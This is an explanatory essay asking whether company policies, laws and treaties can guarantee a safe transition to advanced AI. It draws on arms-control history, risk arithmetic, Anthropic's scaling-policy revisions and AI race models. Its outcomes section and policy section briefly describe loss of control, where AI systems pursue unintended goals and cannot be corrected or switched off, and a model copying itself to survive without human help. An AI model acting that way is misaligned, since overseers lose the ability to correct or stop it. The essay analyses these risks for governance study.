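# Can Institutions Guarantee a Safe Transition to Advanced AI?

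## What a guarantee of safety would mean

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Governments, companies and researchers have proposed many ways to keep humanity safe during its development, including company promises, safety laws, international treaties and a single world authority. Some of these are already in force. How much their supporters can claim for them depends on the meaning of "safe", which people use for anything from "somewhat less dangerous" to "certain not to end in catastrophe".

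*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) starts from the premise that transformative AI is a real possibility within ten years. It argues that governments cannot wait until such AI arrives to build the capacity to oversee it, because doing so takes years. Superintelligence is a stronger notion and means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. The definition quoted in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) includes scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. AI could be transformative without being superintelligent, since a million copies of a merely competent AI researcher might be enough. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models of their day, work on alignment but have not solved it.

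At the end of 2026 AI surpasses most people at some kinds of mental work and trails them at others. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by "time horizon", the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that a model completes half the time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that this length doubled every four months in METR's original measurements. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds much longer tasks and finds that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworks the analysis and changes the doubling time by less than 10 percent, though the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3. Models do worse where success is a matter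 of judgment. Newsroom America reports that models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful. Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations from benchmarks overstate the horizon on real work inside OpenAI and Google by factors of 33 and 41. Even so, AI already speeds up its own development. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities at the developer Anthropic now advance about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI doing research probably accounts for most of the change. The full form of this feedback is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems.

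### The outcomes to avoid

A safe transition has to avoid at least four outcomes. The most discussed is loss of control, in which AI systems pursue goals nobody intended and people can no longer correct the systems or switch them off.

People could use an AI system to cause a catastrophe even if it always follows instructions. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to bring about the apocalypse with chemical and biological weapons. Its attacks killed dozens of people, and police found enough sarin to kill more than four million. The main thing such groups have lacked is competence, which a sufficiently capable AI system could provide.

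The third outcome is war. A state that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage from AI may attack before that happens, and AI that could find or disable nuclear forces would give both sides a reason to strike first. The last outcome is a permanent seizure of power. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, police and officials who might refuse an order. A small group with AI systems to do that work would need those people much less, and its rule could become so stable that later generations could not change it, a condition called lock-in.

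A guarantee of safety would have to cover more than deaths. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates the loss of biological survival from the loss of civilizational capacity and the loss of meaningful human agency. A transition in which nobody died could still fail if people lost meaningful agency.

A remedy for one danger can also leave another in place or make it worse. Alignment addresses loss of control, but a perfectly obedient system would serve a dictator or a cult as readily as anyone else. Nielsen argues for this reason that aligning individual systems does not make the world safe. Other people can build systems without the same restrictions, or remove the restrictions from existing ones. A powerful world authority might prevent misuse and war while making it easier to seize power. Anyone who claims that a transition is safe therefore has to specify which outcomes the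 claim covers.

### Lower risk, limited risk and no risk

Supporters of an arrangement may claim that it lowers the chance of catastrophe, keeps the chance below a stated limit, or removes it altogether. These claims need very different evidence. Showing that the arrangement lowers the risk requires a fair comparison between the world with it and the world without it. Showing that the risk stays below a limit requires an upper bound that holds even if the unfavourable assumptions turn out to be true. Only the third claim is a guarantee in the full sense, and showing it would require closing off every route to catastrophe, including routes that nobody has thought of.

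In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a regulator that makes two promises about a leading AI company: that the monthly chance of catastrophe will stay under a ceiling of roughly 1 percent, and that no stage of development will arrive more than 12 months late, so that a rival cannot take the lead. The company divides its computing power among customers, research on stronger models and safety research. Without protection, the final model in Gan's scenario would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research must halve the danger about 5.8 times. If all computing power went to safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months and the whole reduction about 17 months. Development would last 18 months at full speed and could last 30 with the permitted delay. The two promises are therefore compatible only if safety research is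 at least 0.57 times as productive as the scenario assumes.

Gan then constructs a policy under which both promises hold if safety research is somewhat more productive. At the lowest productivity where it works, the policy cuts the chance of catastrophe over the whole period from 75 percent at full speed to 8 percent. Gan uses the word "guarantee" for a promise that holds at every level of productivity the regulator cannot rule out. The policy guarantees a limit on the risk of catastrophe, not survival, and only if safety research is productive enough. Nobody has measured how productive it is. The inputs are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the figures illustrate the logic and should not be read as a forecast.

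A monthly limit can also sound stricter than it is. A hazard of 1 percent a month adds up to about 11 percent over a year and 26 percent over 30 months.

People often treat evidence that institutions lower risk as proof that they will prevent catastrophe, which is a much stronger claim. Nielsen discusses an example that he considers the sceptics' best reply to worries about superintelligence. Sceptics point out that societies have let thousands of innovations go ahead and dealt with the problems as they appeared, as with the Montreal Protocol for the ozone hole and the non-proliferation treaty for nuclear weapons. They conclude that "institutional safety and real-world barriers will keep us safe." This record is decent evidence that institutions reduce danger, but it does not guarantee safety. If every year since 1945 had carried a 1 percent chance of global catastrophe, there would still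 be about a 45 percent chance of eighty years passing without one, so we cannot tell from a clean record of that length whether the world is safe or rather dangerous. Nielsen's own objection is that the reply depends on AI improving slowly enough for institutions to adapt. He also recalls that Admiral William Leahy, speaking as an expert in explosives, assured President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

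### Step risks and state risks

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished two kinds of risk by how they depend on time. A state risk comes from remaining in some condition and accumulates for as long as the condition lasts. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives asteroids as the standard example, because without a means of deflecting them, the chance of a collision grows over time. A step risk, or transition risk, comes from passing from one condition to another, and people incur it once. The usual example is the creation of the first superintelligence. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares the choice of when to create it to the choice facing a patient with severe heart disease. An operation might kill him, but without it he runs a small risk of dying every day, and that risk accumulates.

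Delay lengthens exposure to every state risk that superintelligence might have ended, such as nuclear war or engineered pandemics. It may lower the step risk, but only if people use the time to make the step safer. Bostrom summarises a simple model by Binder (2021) in which waiting helps as long as the chance of a safe launch grows proportionally faster than background risk reduces the chance of surviving until the launch. Suppose a launch today has an 80 percent chance of going well and another year of research would raise this to 82 percent. Waiting would then improve the overall odds of survival if the background risk for that year is below about 2.4 percent, because 0.82 × (1 − 0.024) is roughly 0.80.

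Whether delaying superintelligence would reduce overall risk depends heavily on which background risks one counts. McAleese guesses that a year of alignment research would cut the risk from superintelligence by about one percentage point, while a year's exposure to natural catastrophes adds about 0.0001 of a point. On those figures, a year's delay removes about 10,000 times as much risk as it adds. Human-made dangers narrow the gap, but it is much harder to estimate by how much.

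AI itself also carries both kinds of risk, and Gan's model includes this. Each advance to a stronger and less familiar model creates step risk. Keeping a model in use creates state risk, since every month gives it further chances to do harm. If developers slow down but make the same advances, the step risk stays the same and they add months of state risk, unless safety research improves in the meantime. A pause stops new steps while it lasts, but the models already in use still carry state risk.

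### How small risks add up

If the chance of catastrophe is h every year, the chance of getting through T years without one is (1 − h)^T.

| Yearly risk | Survival over 100 years | Over 1,000 years | Over 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | effectively zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

A 0.1 percent annual risk of catastrophe, which most people would accept in many other settings, leaves about a 37 percent chance of surviving a millennium. Cutting that risk to a tenth gives about the same chance of surviving ten millennia. At any constant risk above zero, catastrophe becomes practically certain over a long enough period.

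The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) state in *Existential Risk and Growth* that, when risk changes over time, the chance of surviving indefinitely is e^(−X), where X is the sum of all future risk (strictly, the area under the curve of risk against time). That chance is above zero only if X is finite. If a yearly risk starts at 1 percent and shrinks by 2 percent of its value each year, the risks add up to 0.5, and the chance of lasting survival is about 61 percent. If the risk instead falls as 1 percent divided by the number of years elapsed, the sum grows without limit and the chance of survival falls toward zero, but so slowly that it would still be about 87 percent after a million years. For any period that people can plan for, the size of the sum therefore matters more than whether it is finite.

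In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's basic model, a permanent halt to development would not guarantee safety. Danger depends on the technology a society already has, so a world that stops developing keeps its present level of danger forever and cannot survive indefinitely. They acknowledge that where the danger lies in taking the next step, stopping can lower it, because some of the dangerous experiments never happen. They also do not show that later technology will be safer, and they cite the philosopher David Thorstad's complaint that writers have mostly asserted, without much defence, that humanity is passing through a temporary "time of perils".

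### Four questions for any arrangement

A guarantee of safety is limited by whom it binds. A company's promise does not bind its competitors, and a national law does not bind other countries. Gan uses estimates from the AI Futures Project that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. By these estimates, restraint by one country alone would protect the world for about a year. Rules for developers may also fail to cover the people who use their products. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that it cost only a few hundred dollars to retrain an openly available model so that it gave far more help with pandemic agents.

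Whether anyone can detect a breach depends on what the rule requires inspectors to see. In Gan's account, inspectors enforcing a pause must confirm that no computing power is training or improving models. To enforce a risk ceiling, they must assess the hazard itself, which no instrument measures. Outsiders may also lack access to the evidence. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said the material could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to reveal that there were redactions, but outsiders could not check its reasoning.

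A guarantee of safety requires that someone can stop a breach in time. An inspector who finds a violation may have no power to end it, or may find it too late. A particular worry is breakout, in which a party leaves or cheats on an agreement and reaches the forbidden capability before others can respond. If time horizons double every four months, they grow eightfold between annual inspections. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues more broadly that rapid AI progress would force decisions much faster than human institutions are designed to make them.

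An enforcement agency could fail by losing its budget or independence, or by making a mistake, and the more the world relies on it, the more harm its failure would do. It could also abuse its power. Bostrom has argued that if a technology let almost anyone destroy civilization, every state would need the machinery for continuous surveillance of its citizens. The essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* criticises that position because of its implications for political liberty. Officials who could watch everyone and stop anyone would also have most of what they needed to seize power permanently.

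## What nuclear and biological arms control achieved

Governments' past attempts to bring nuclear and biological weapons under common control are the best evidence of what institutions can achieve. Proposals for governing AI often borrow from them. UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities around the world (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, preferred the model of the commission that regulates American nuclear power plants.

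### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up on certain conditions. Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented it at the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented a plan for an International Atomic Development Authority. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he proposed that the Authority own or manage every nuclear activity that could endanger world security, and license and inspect all other nuclear work. It alone would do research on atomic explosives, so that its staff would know enough to recognise misuse.

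International ownership would have made inspection much easier. Where states may run nuclear plants for peaceful purposes, inspectors have to work out what each plant is really for. Under Baruch's plan, only the Authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, so any other such plant would be a violation. Baruch thought a country starting from nothing would need several years to build a bomb, but one that seized an Authority plant on its own soil might need only 12 months. He therefore wanted swift punishment that no great power could veto in the UN Security Council.

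Baruch did not present this as a complete guarantee. He quoted a November 1945 declaration in which the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada conceded that no system of safeguards would "of itself provide an effective guarantee" against a nation bent on aggression. They thought that only preventing war would give complete protection.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered five days later. He proposed to ban nuclear weapons first and consider enforcement afterwards, with the veto intact, according to OSTI's *International Control*. In December, ten members of the Commission voted for Baruch's proposals and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, according to Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

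Much of the Soviet objection was to the order of the plan's steps. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that the plan began with a survey of Soviet resources and let the United States keep its bombs until the last stage. The Americans could have withdrawn halfway through, having learned a great deal and given up little. Inspectors would also have located the sites that American bombers would need to destroy. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy could have solved this, because any monitoring intrusive enough to reassure the Americans would have looked like a mortal threat to the Soviets.

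Neither side was strongly committed to international control in any case. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have abandoned it. Zaidi and Dafoe find that by mid-1946 the American administration had lost any hope it had of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda. Many American officials also expected their nuclear monopoly to last for years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and by 1959 the two countries had more than 10,000 warheads.

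Some American critics considered the quarrel over the veto pointless. If a great power broke the agreement, the others would have to threaten war or accept the breach, whatever the voting rules. Any agreement meant to bind the strongest states faces the same difficulty.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The nuclear powers later settled for keeping their number small. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes the bargain in the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). States that had already tested nuclear weapons agreed not to share the technology, and the other members agreed not to acquire the weapons. In return, the treaty offered them help with civilian nuclear energy and a promise from the nuclear states to negotiate disarmament, though it set no deadline. The treaty has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026).

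*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker 2023) explains how the inspections work. Each member without nuclear weapons reports how much nuclear material it has and where. IAEA inspectors visit these declared sites, count and sample the material, and use cameras to watch it between visits. They come every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material, to discover a diversion before anyone could finish a bomb. For the most sensitive material, the IAEA aims for a 90 to 95 percent chance of detecting a diversion, but this applies only to sites the inspectors know about. The IAEA reports serious breaches to the Security Council, and governments decide what to do. The treaty specifies no penalties.

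By Baker's account no state has acquired nuclear weapons while it was a party to the treaty, though seven parties pursued them. Ten states are widely believed to have built nuclear weapons at some time:

- The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China tested theirs before the treaty existed.
- India, Pakistan and Israel never joined it.
- North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal and later tested a bomb.
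- South Africa built a small arsenal in secret and dismantled it before joining.

Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also inherited Soviet warheads in 1991 and had sent them all to Russia by 1996. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, whereas President Kennedy feared in 1963 that there might be fifteen or twenty by 1975.

It is hard to say how much of this the treaty achieved. The United States promised to defend its allies, which gave them less need for their own bombs, and it pressed several of them to stop trying to build one. Governments determined to have the bomb could also stay outside the treaty, which makes the members' record look better. Still, members made seven attempts and none built a bomb while in the treaty, which is good evidence that the whole arrangement lowered the risk of proliferation.

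The original agreements gave the IAEA very limited means of finding facilities that a state had not declared. Baker reports several explanations: negotiators had expected intelligence agencies to report secret plants, had thought such plants too difficult for most countries to build, and had considered wider access politically unacceptable. Iraq exploited this gap by running a secret weapons programme in buildings next to the ones inspectors were visiting, and it came close to building a bomb. Outsiders discovered how close only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War.

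Governments then strengthened the system. The IAEA began to take environmental samples, which can reveal traces of nuclear work, and drew up the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to undeclared places at short notice. Baker finds no known major failure where this protocol applies, but the evidence is limited because Iran is the only state known to have pursued a weapons programme under it. Inspectors did find uranium particles at three suspected Iranian sites. However, each state must ratify the protocol separately, and in 2021 the IAEA was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states that had it in force had undeclared material or activities.

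The treaty is now under strain. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that its members failed to agree on a final document in May 2026, for the third conference in a row. The United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never have nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear facilities. Those attacks make it harder to dismiss the Soviet worry of 1946 that opening sites to inspectors also shows a country's enemies where to attack.

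### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a class of weapons but has no inspectorate. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, contrasts it with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets inspectors visit declared plants. Many governments thought biological weapons had little military value, and the United States had renounced its own in 1969. A member that suspected another of cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

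The Soviet Union joined the convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that also made medicines and vaccines. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people, who prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments had suspicions, but they learned the programme's size only when a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

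Inspectors might have missed the programme too, because the equipment that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons, and a laboratory can destroy the evidence quickly. The biological case differs from Iraq in how governments responded. They spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, and the convention still has no such system.

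### Two near misses

None of these agreements abolished the largest nuclear arsenals. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that the world had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles, roughly 130 more than a year earlier. SIPRI estimates that 2,100 to 2,200 were on high alert. These arsenals pose a state risk, meaning one that accumulates for as long as they exist, and on at least two occasions avoiding disaster may have depended on one person's judgment.

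On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers found the Soviet submarine B-59 and dropped small explosive charges to make it surface. The Americans did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The air aboard was hot and foul, and the crew had lost contact with Moscow and could not tell whether war had begun. By one crew member's later account, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered his men to ready the torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer of the submarine brigade, helped to calm him, and the submarine surfaced. Witnesses disagree about how close Savitsky came to firing. Arkhipov was on B-59 by chance, since the brigade had sent four submarines and he could have sailed in any of them.

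In the early hours of 26 September 1983, Soviet warning satellites detected what appeared to be the launch of an American missile, followed by four more. Relations were already very bad because Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks before. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre, had minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reasoned that the United States would hardly start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new system. He reported a false alarm, though he was not sure. Sunlight on high clouds had triggered the alarm. Petrov could not have ordered a counterattack himself, and his superiors might have doubted the warning too. But if he had confirmed the attack, the leadership would have had very little time to decide how to respond.

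### What the years without nuclear war can show

There has been no nuclear war in the 77 years since a second country acquired the bomb. That record is compatible with a yearly risk of 1 percent, but it is evidence against much higher risks. At 3 percent a year, the chance of 77 years without nuclear war would have been almost 10 percent, and at 10 percent a year it would have been about 1 in 3,300.

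Survivor bias weakens the evidence further. If a catastrophe kills everyone, nobody is left to record it, so anyone who looks back will find a history without one. If 1,000 planets faced a 3 percent yearly risk of extinction and another 1,000 faced a 0.1 percent risk, about 96 of the first group and 926 of the second would still have inhabitants after 77 years. Historians on all of these planets would see the same record of no extinctions. Philosophers disagree about what those historians should conclude. Some think they learn nothing from having survived, because they could not have observed anything else. Others think survival is still evidence of safety, since about nine in ten of the surviving planets are from the safer group.

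The bias is milder for nuclear war, which would probably leave many survivors, than for a loss of control over AI that killed everyone. Near misses partly avoid the bias, because people live to describe them. If there had been ten incidents, each with a 5 percent chance of leading to war, the chance of at least one war would have been about 40 percent. Nobody knows the real figures, but incidents like those of 1962 and 1983 make it hard to argue that the peace was secure.

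### How far the comparison with AI holds

Baker asks whether governments could verify a treaty on AI as they verify nuclear ones. He considers only the training of large models on thousands of specialised chips, where verification looks most promising. In some ways the tasks are alike. Both technologies have civilian and military uses, and inspectors would have to check companies as well as governments without exposing their secrets. Chips are physical objects that inspectors can count. A few firms dominate the supply of the most advanced chips, whereas sources of uranium are more scattered.

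Inspectors who count chips still cannot tell what the chips are computing. To solve this, Baker proposes building a mechanism into each chip, such as a log of its activity that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. Nuclear inspectors have never had to verify anything like this. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes the related objection that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, while there is no comparable way to detect in advance that an AI system will do harm.

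Software is also much easier to spread than bomb material. The IAEA assumes that a bomb takes about 8 kilograms of plutonium (critics think less would do), and a thief would have to remove that much from the owner's stock. Copying a trained model leaves the original in place, and each copy can be copied again. Control over chips can therefore limit who trains a dangerous model, but it is much less effective once the model has leaked.

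Secret AI development may also be harder to detect than secret nuclear work. Nuclear explosions shake the ground, and an international network of sensor stations detected all six of North Korea's known tests. Uranium enrichment scatters particles that inspectors can collect. Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI. A very large training run needs a data centre, chips and a lot of electricity, so outsiders may notice the building, but they would not know what was happening inside.

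Nuclear weapons and advanced AI may differ most in who wants them and why. Governments wanted nuclear weapons mainly for security and prestige, and civilian nuclear power was a separate and limited business. Companies are building advanced AI because customers pay for it, and Dasdan argues that almost every commercial advance also has military value. An agreement that removed the military motive would leave the commercial one in place. Zaidi and Dafoe add that extra nuclear weapons bring little benefit once a state can be sure of retaliating after an attack, while no such point is visible for AI. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology for which they had no ready substitute. Dasdan's admittedly qualitative comparison lists no substitute for AI.

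### Why the precedents still favour restraint

These differences make a guarantee look further away for AI than it was for nuclear weapons, but they do not make restraint pointless. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) notes that states have sometimes limited weapons even in wartime, and argues that success depends on whether they want a limit and whether one is feasible. Both can change. The Soviet Union rejected inspections in the arms agreements of 1972 because it feared espionage, but in 1987 it agreed to let American inspectors into its missile bases. Under the later New START treaty, which has now expired, inspectors counted the warheads on a missile through a soft cover that hid their design.

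Baker argues from this history that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable obstacles to verifying limits on large-scale AI training would be no worse than ones governments have already overcome. He estimates that the direct costs of inspection would be similar to or lower than those of nuclear inspections. But the argument depends on technology that did not exist when he wrote, above all a secure and affordable way to check what chips are doing without revealing private data. It also doesn't address whether governments would agree to a treaty.

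He also recommends starting with a limited system that is easy to extend. The strongest nuclear inspections all grew out of weaker ones, and the original NPT agreements were hard to fix because major changes needed ratification country by country. The IAEA had been checking declared sites under those agreements for about twenty years when the Gulf War exposed Iraq's programme, and it could still correct its methods because Iraq had not finished a bomb. AI inspectors might not have that much time, and their first failure might leave them unable to learn from it.

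## Safety promises made by single companies

A company can restrict itself without waiting for a treaty. Several frontier developers have published policies that promise safeguards, and sometimes a halt, if their models become dangerous. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023 and removed the policy's central promise in February 2026.

### The promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the American biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. Each level had a threshold (the abilities that put a model in that level) and a list of required safeguards. The models of 2023 were at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic used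 "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Level 3 required enough security to make theft of the model unlikely for criminals and expensive for states. It also required that experts try and fail to get seriously dangerous help from the model before Anthropic released it.

Anthropic promised to stop training a model if it reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready. The company planned to test its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that counts better training methods as if they were extra computing power. It designed the tests to give a warning about a sixfold increase in effective compute before the danger point, so that a model could not become dangerous between two tests. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

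Anthropic's board could change the policy after consulting a separate trust. The company also reserved the right to loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards imminent catastrophe. But it said in a footnote that the danger of other companies' models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous.

Anthropic promised to keep the risk from its own models below a limit, whatever its competitors did. The promise depended on tests that could miss things, and Anthropic conceded in the same document that nobody could yet put an upper bound on what such models can do.

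### What the 2026 revision dropped

The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two lists of safeguards, one that Anthropic plans to follow itself and a much more demanding one that it thinks the whole industry should follow. Under the industry list, developers of AI that can automate the work of top research teams should make a strong case that even the most powerful states could not steal or misuse the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises to do ambitious security research, keep complete records of its AI development and publish reports on risk. It writes of the industry safeguards that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

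Anthropic no longer makes an unconditional promise to pause, but it still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has the lead. If all its close competitors have strong safeguards, it will wait until its own are as good. Neither promise applies when a close competitor lacks strong safeguards, which is when a pause would hurt Anthropic most.

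In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- The thresholds were ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high either. Longer laboratory studies ended after more powerful models were already available.
- Governments had acted slowly and cared more about competitiveness and growth.
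- Some of the higher safeguards might be impossible for one company. The research organisation RAND considered security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

The policy also argues that if one developer pauses while others go ahead with weak protections, the careless developers will set the pace and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but looked likely.

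The argument makes sense, because the total risk depends on what everyone does. But every developer can use it, and if they all do, nobody pauses. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises worthless. Anthropic had always said that it might amend the policy, so the promise depended entirely on the company's wish to keep it. Amendments have also become routine, with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reaching version 3.4 by 8 July.

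### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a mathematical model to show why careful developers might give up their precautions. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

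A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have μ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows how capable either team is. If both choose complete safety, each has a 50 percent chance of winning, with no risk of disaster. If one team lowers its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5 percent. Its chance of winning without causing a disaster is 0.595 × 0.9, or about 53.6 percent, so it gains by cutting safety. The other team has the same reason to cut, and then each can gain by cutting a little more.

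Both teams stop at 0.5. If one team went on to 0.4, it would win more often, but its chance of success would fall from 25 percent to 23.8 percent. Each team now has half the chance of success it would have had with complete safety, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent.

With n teams that know nothing about capabilities, the stable safety level is μ/(en), or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues also derive formulas for teams that know more. With μ = 1, they give these chances of disaster:

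| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In this model, greater enmity between teams always raises the risk, and adding teams usually does too. The exception to the effect of adding teams is when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

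More surprisingly, knowledge of rivals' capabilities can reduce safety. When everyone can see who is ahead, the leader knows that a close rival could overtake it by taking more risk. With enmity at 1, a team that leads by 0.2 can maintain a safety level of only 0.2. This complicates the case for having developers publish their progress, though the model doesn't cover knowledge of rivals' precautions.

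The percentages follow from the assumptions and don't estimate the danger from real companies, which can bargain, merge or face regulation. The mechanism does have some experimental support. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simplified race in which unsafe development was faster. Players responded to their opponent's earlier choices, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option.

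Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, asks how much one company could achieve by slowing down. The scenario is the same as in Gan's model of a regulator, with safety spending fixed and companies choosing how much computing power to put into research on stronger models. A common rule that served the companies' joint interests would lengthen development from 18 months to 69 and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 4.1 percent. If only one company adopted the slower pace, its rivals would slow down only partway, and the industry would get only part of the benefit.

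In Gan's scenario, devoting more computing power to safety would not make up for the speed of the race. If every company raised that share from 5 to 25 percent but kept racing, the chance of catastrophe would still be 53.6 percent.

### Ownership structures meant to resist profit

A company is more likely to keep a safety promise under competitive pressure if the people who can cancel the promise do not profit from doing so. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to arrange this.

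OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later opened a for-profit subsidiary. Silicon UK explains that the nonprofit's board kept control of the subsidiary. Microsoft invested billions in the subsidiary but had no direct say in its governance. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within five days. Fortune (2024) reports that three directors who focused on safety lost their seats.

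The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but it could not run the company without its staff, many of whom had a financial stake in its growth. The board never said it had acted over safety, so the episode provides little evidence about how well it judged risk. It does show that a board with formal control can have very little power when employees and investors oppose its decision.

In October 2024, Fortune (2024) predicted that OpenAI's for-profit side would become dominant. After objections, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. In October 2025 it turned its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. The nonprofit kept about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the directors. OpenAI's board had much the same kind of power in 2023 but failed to use it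 effectively.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to consist of independent trustees with no financial interest in the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, says the Trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. A company owned by the seven founders will have 50.1 percent of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of the other directors. Outside investors will therefore find it hard to take control, but much depends on the founders.

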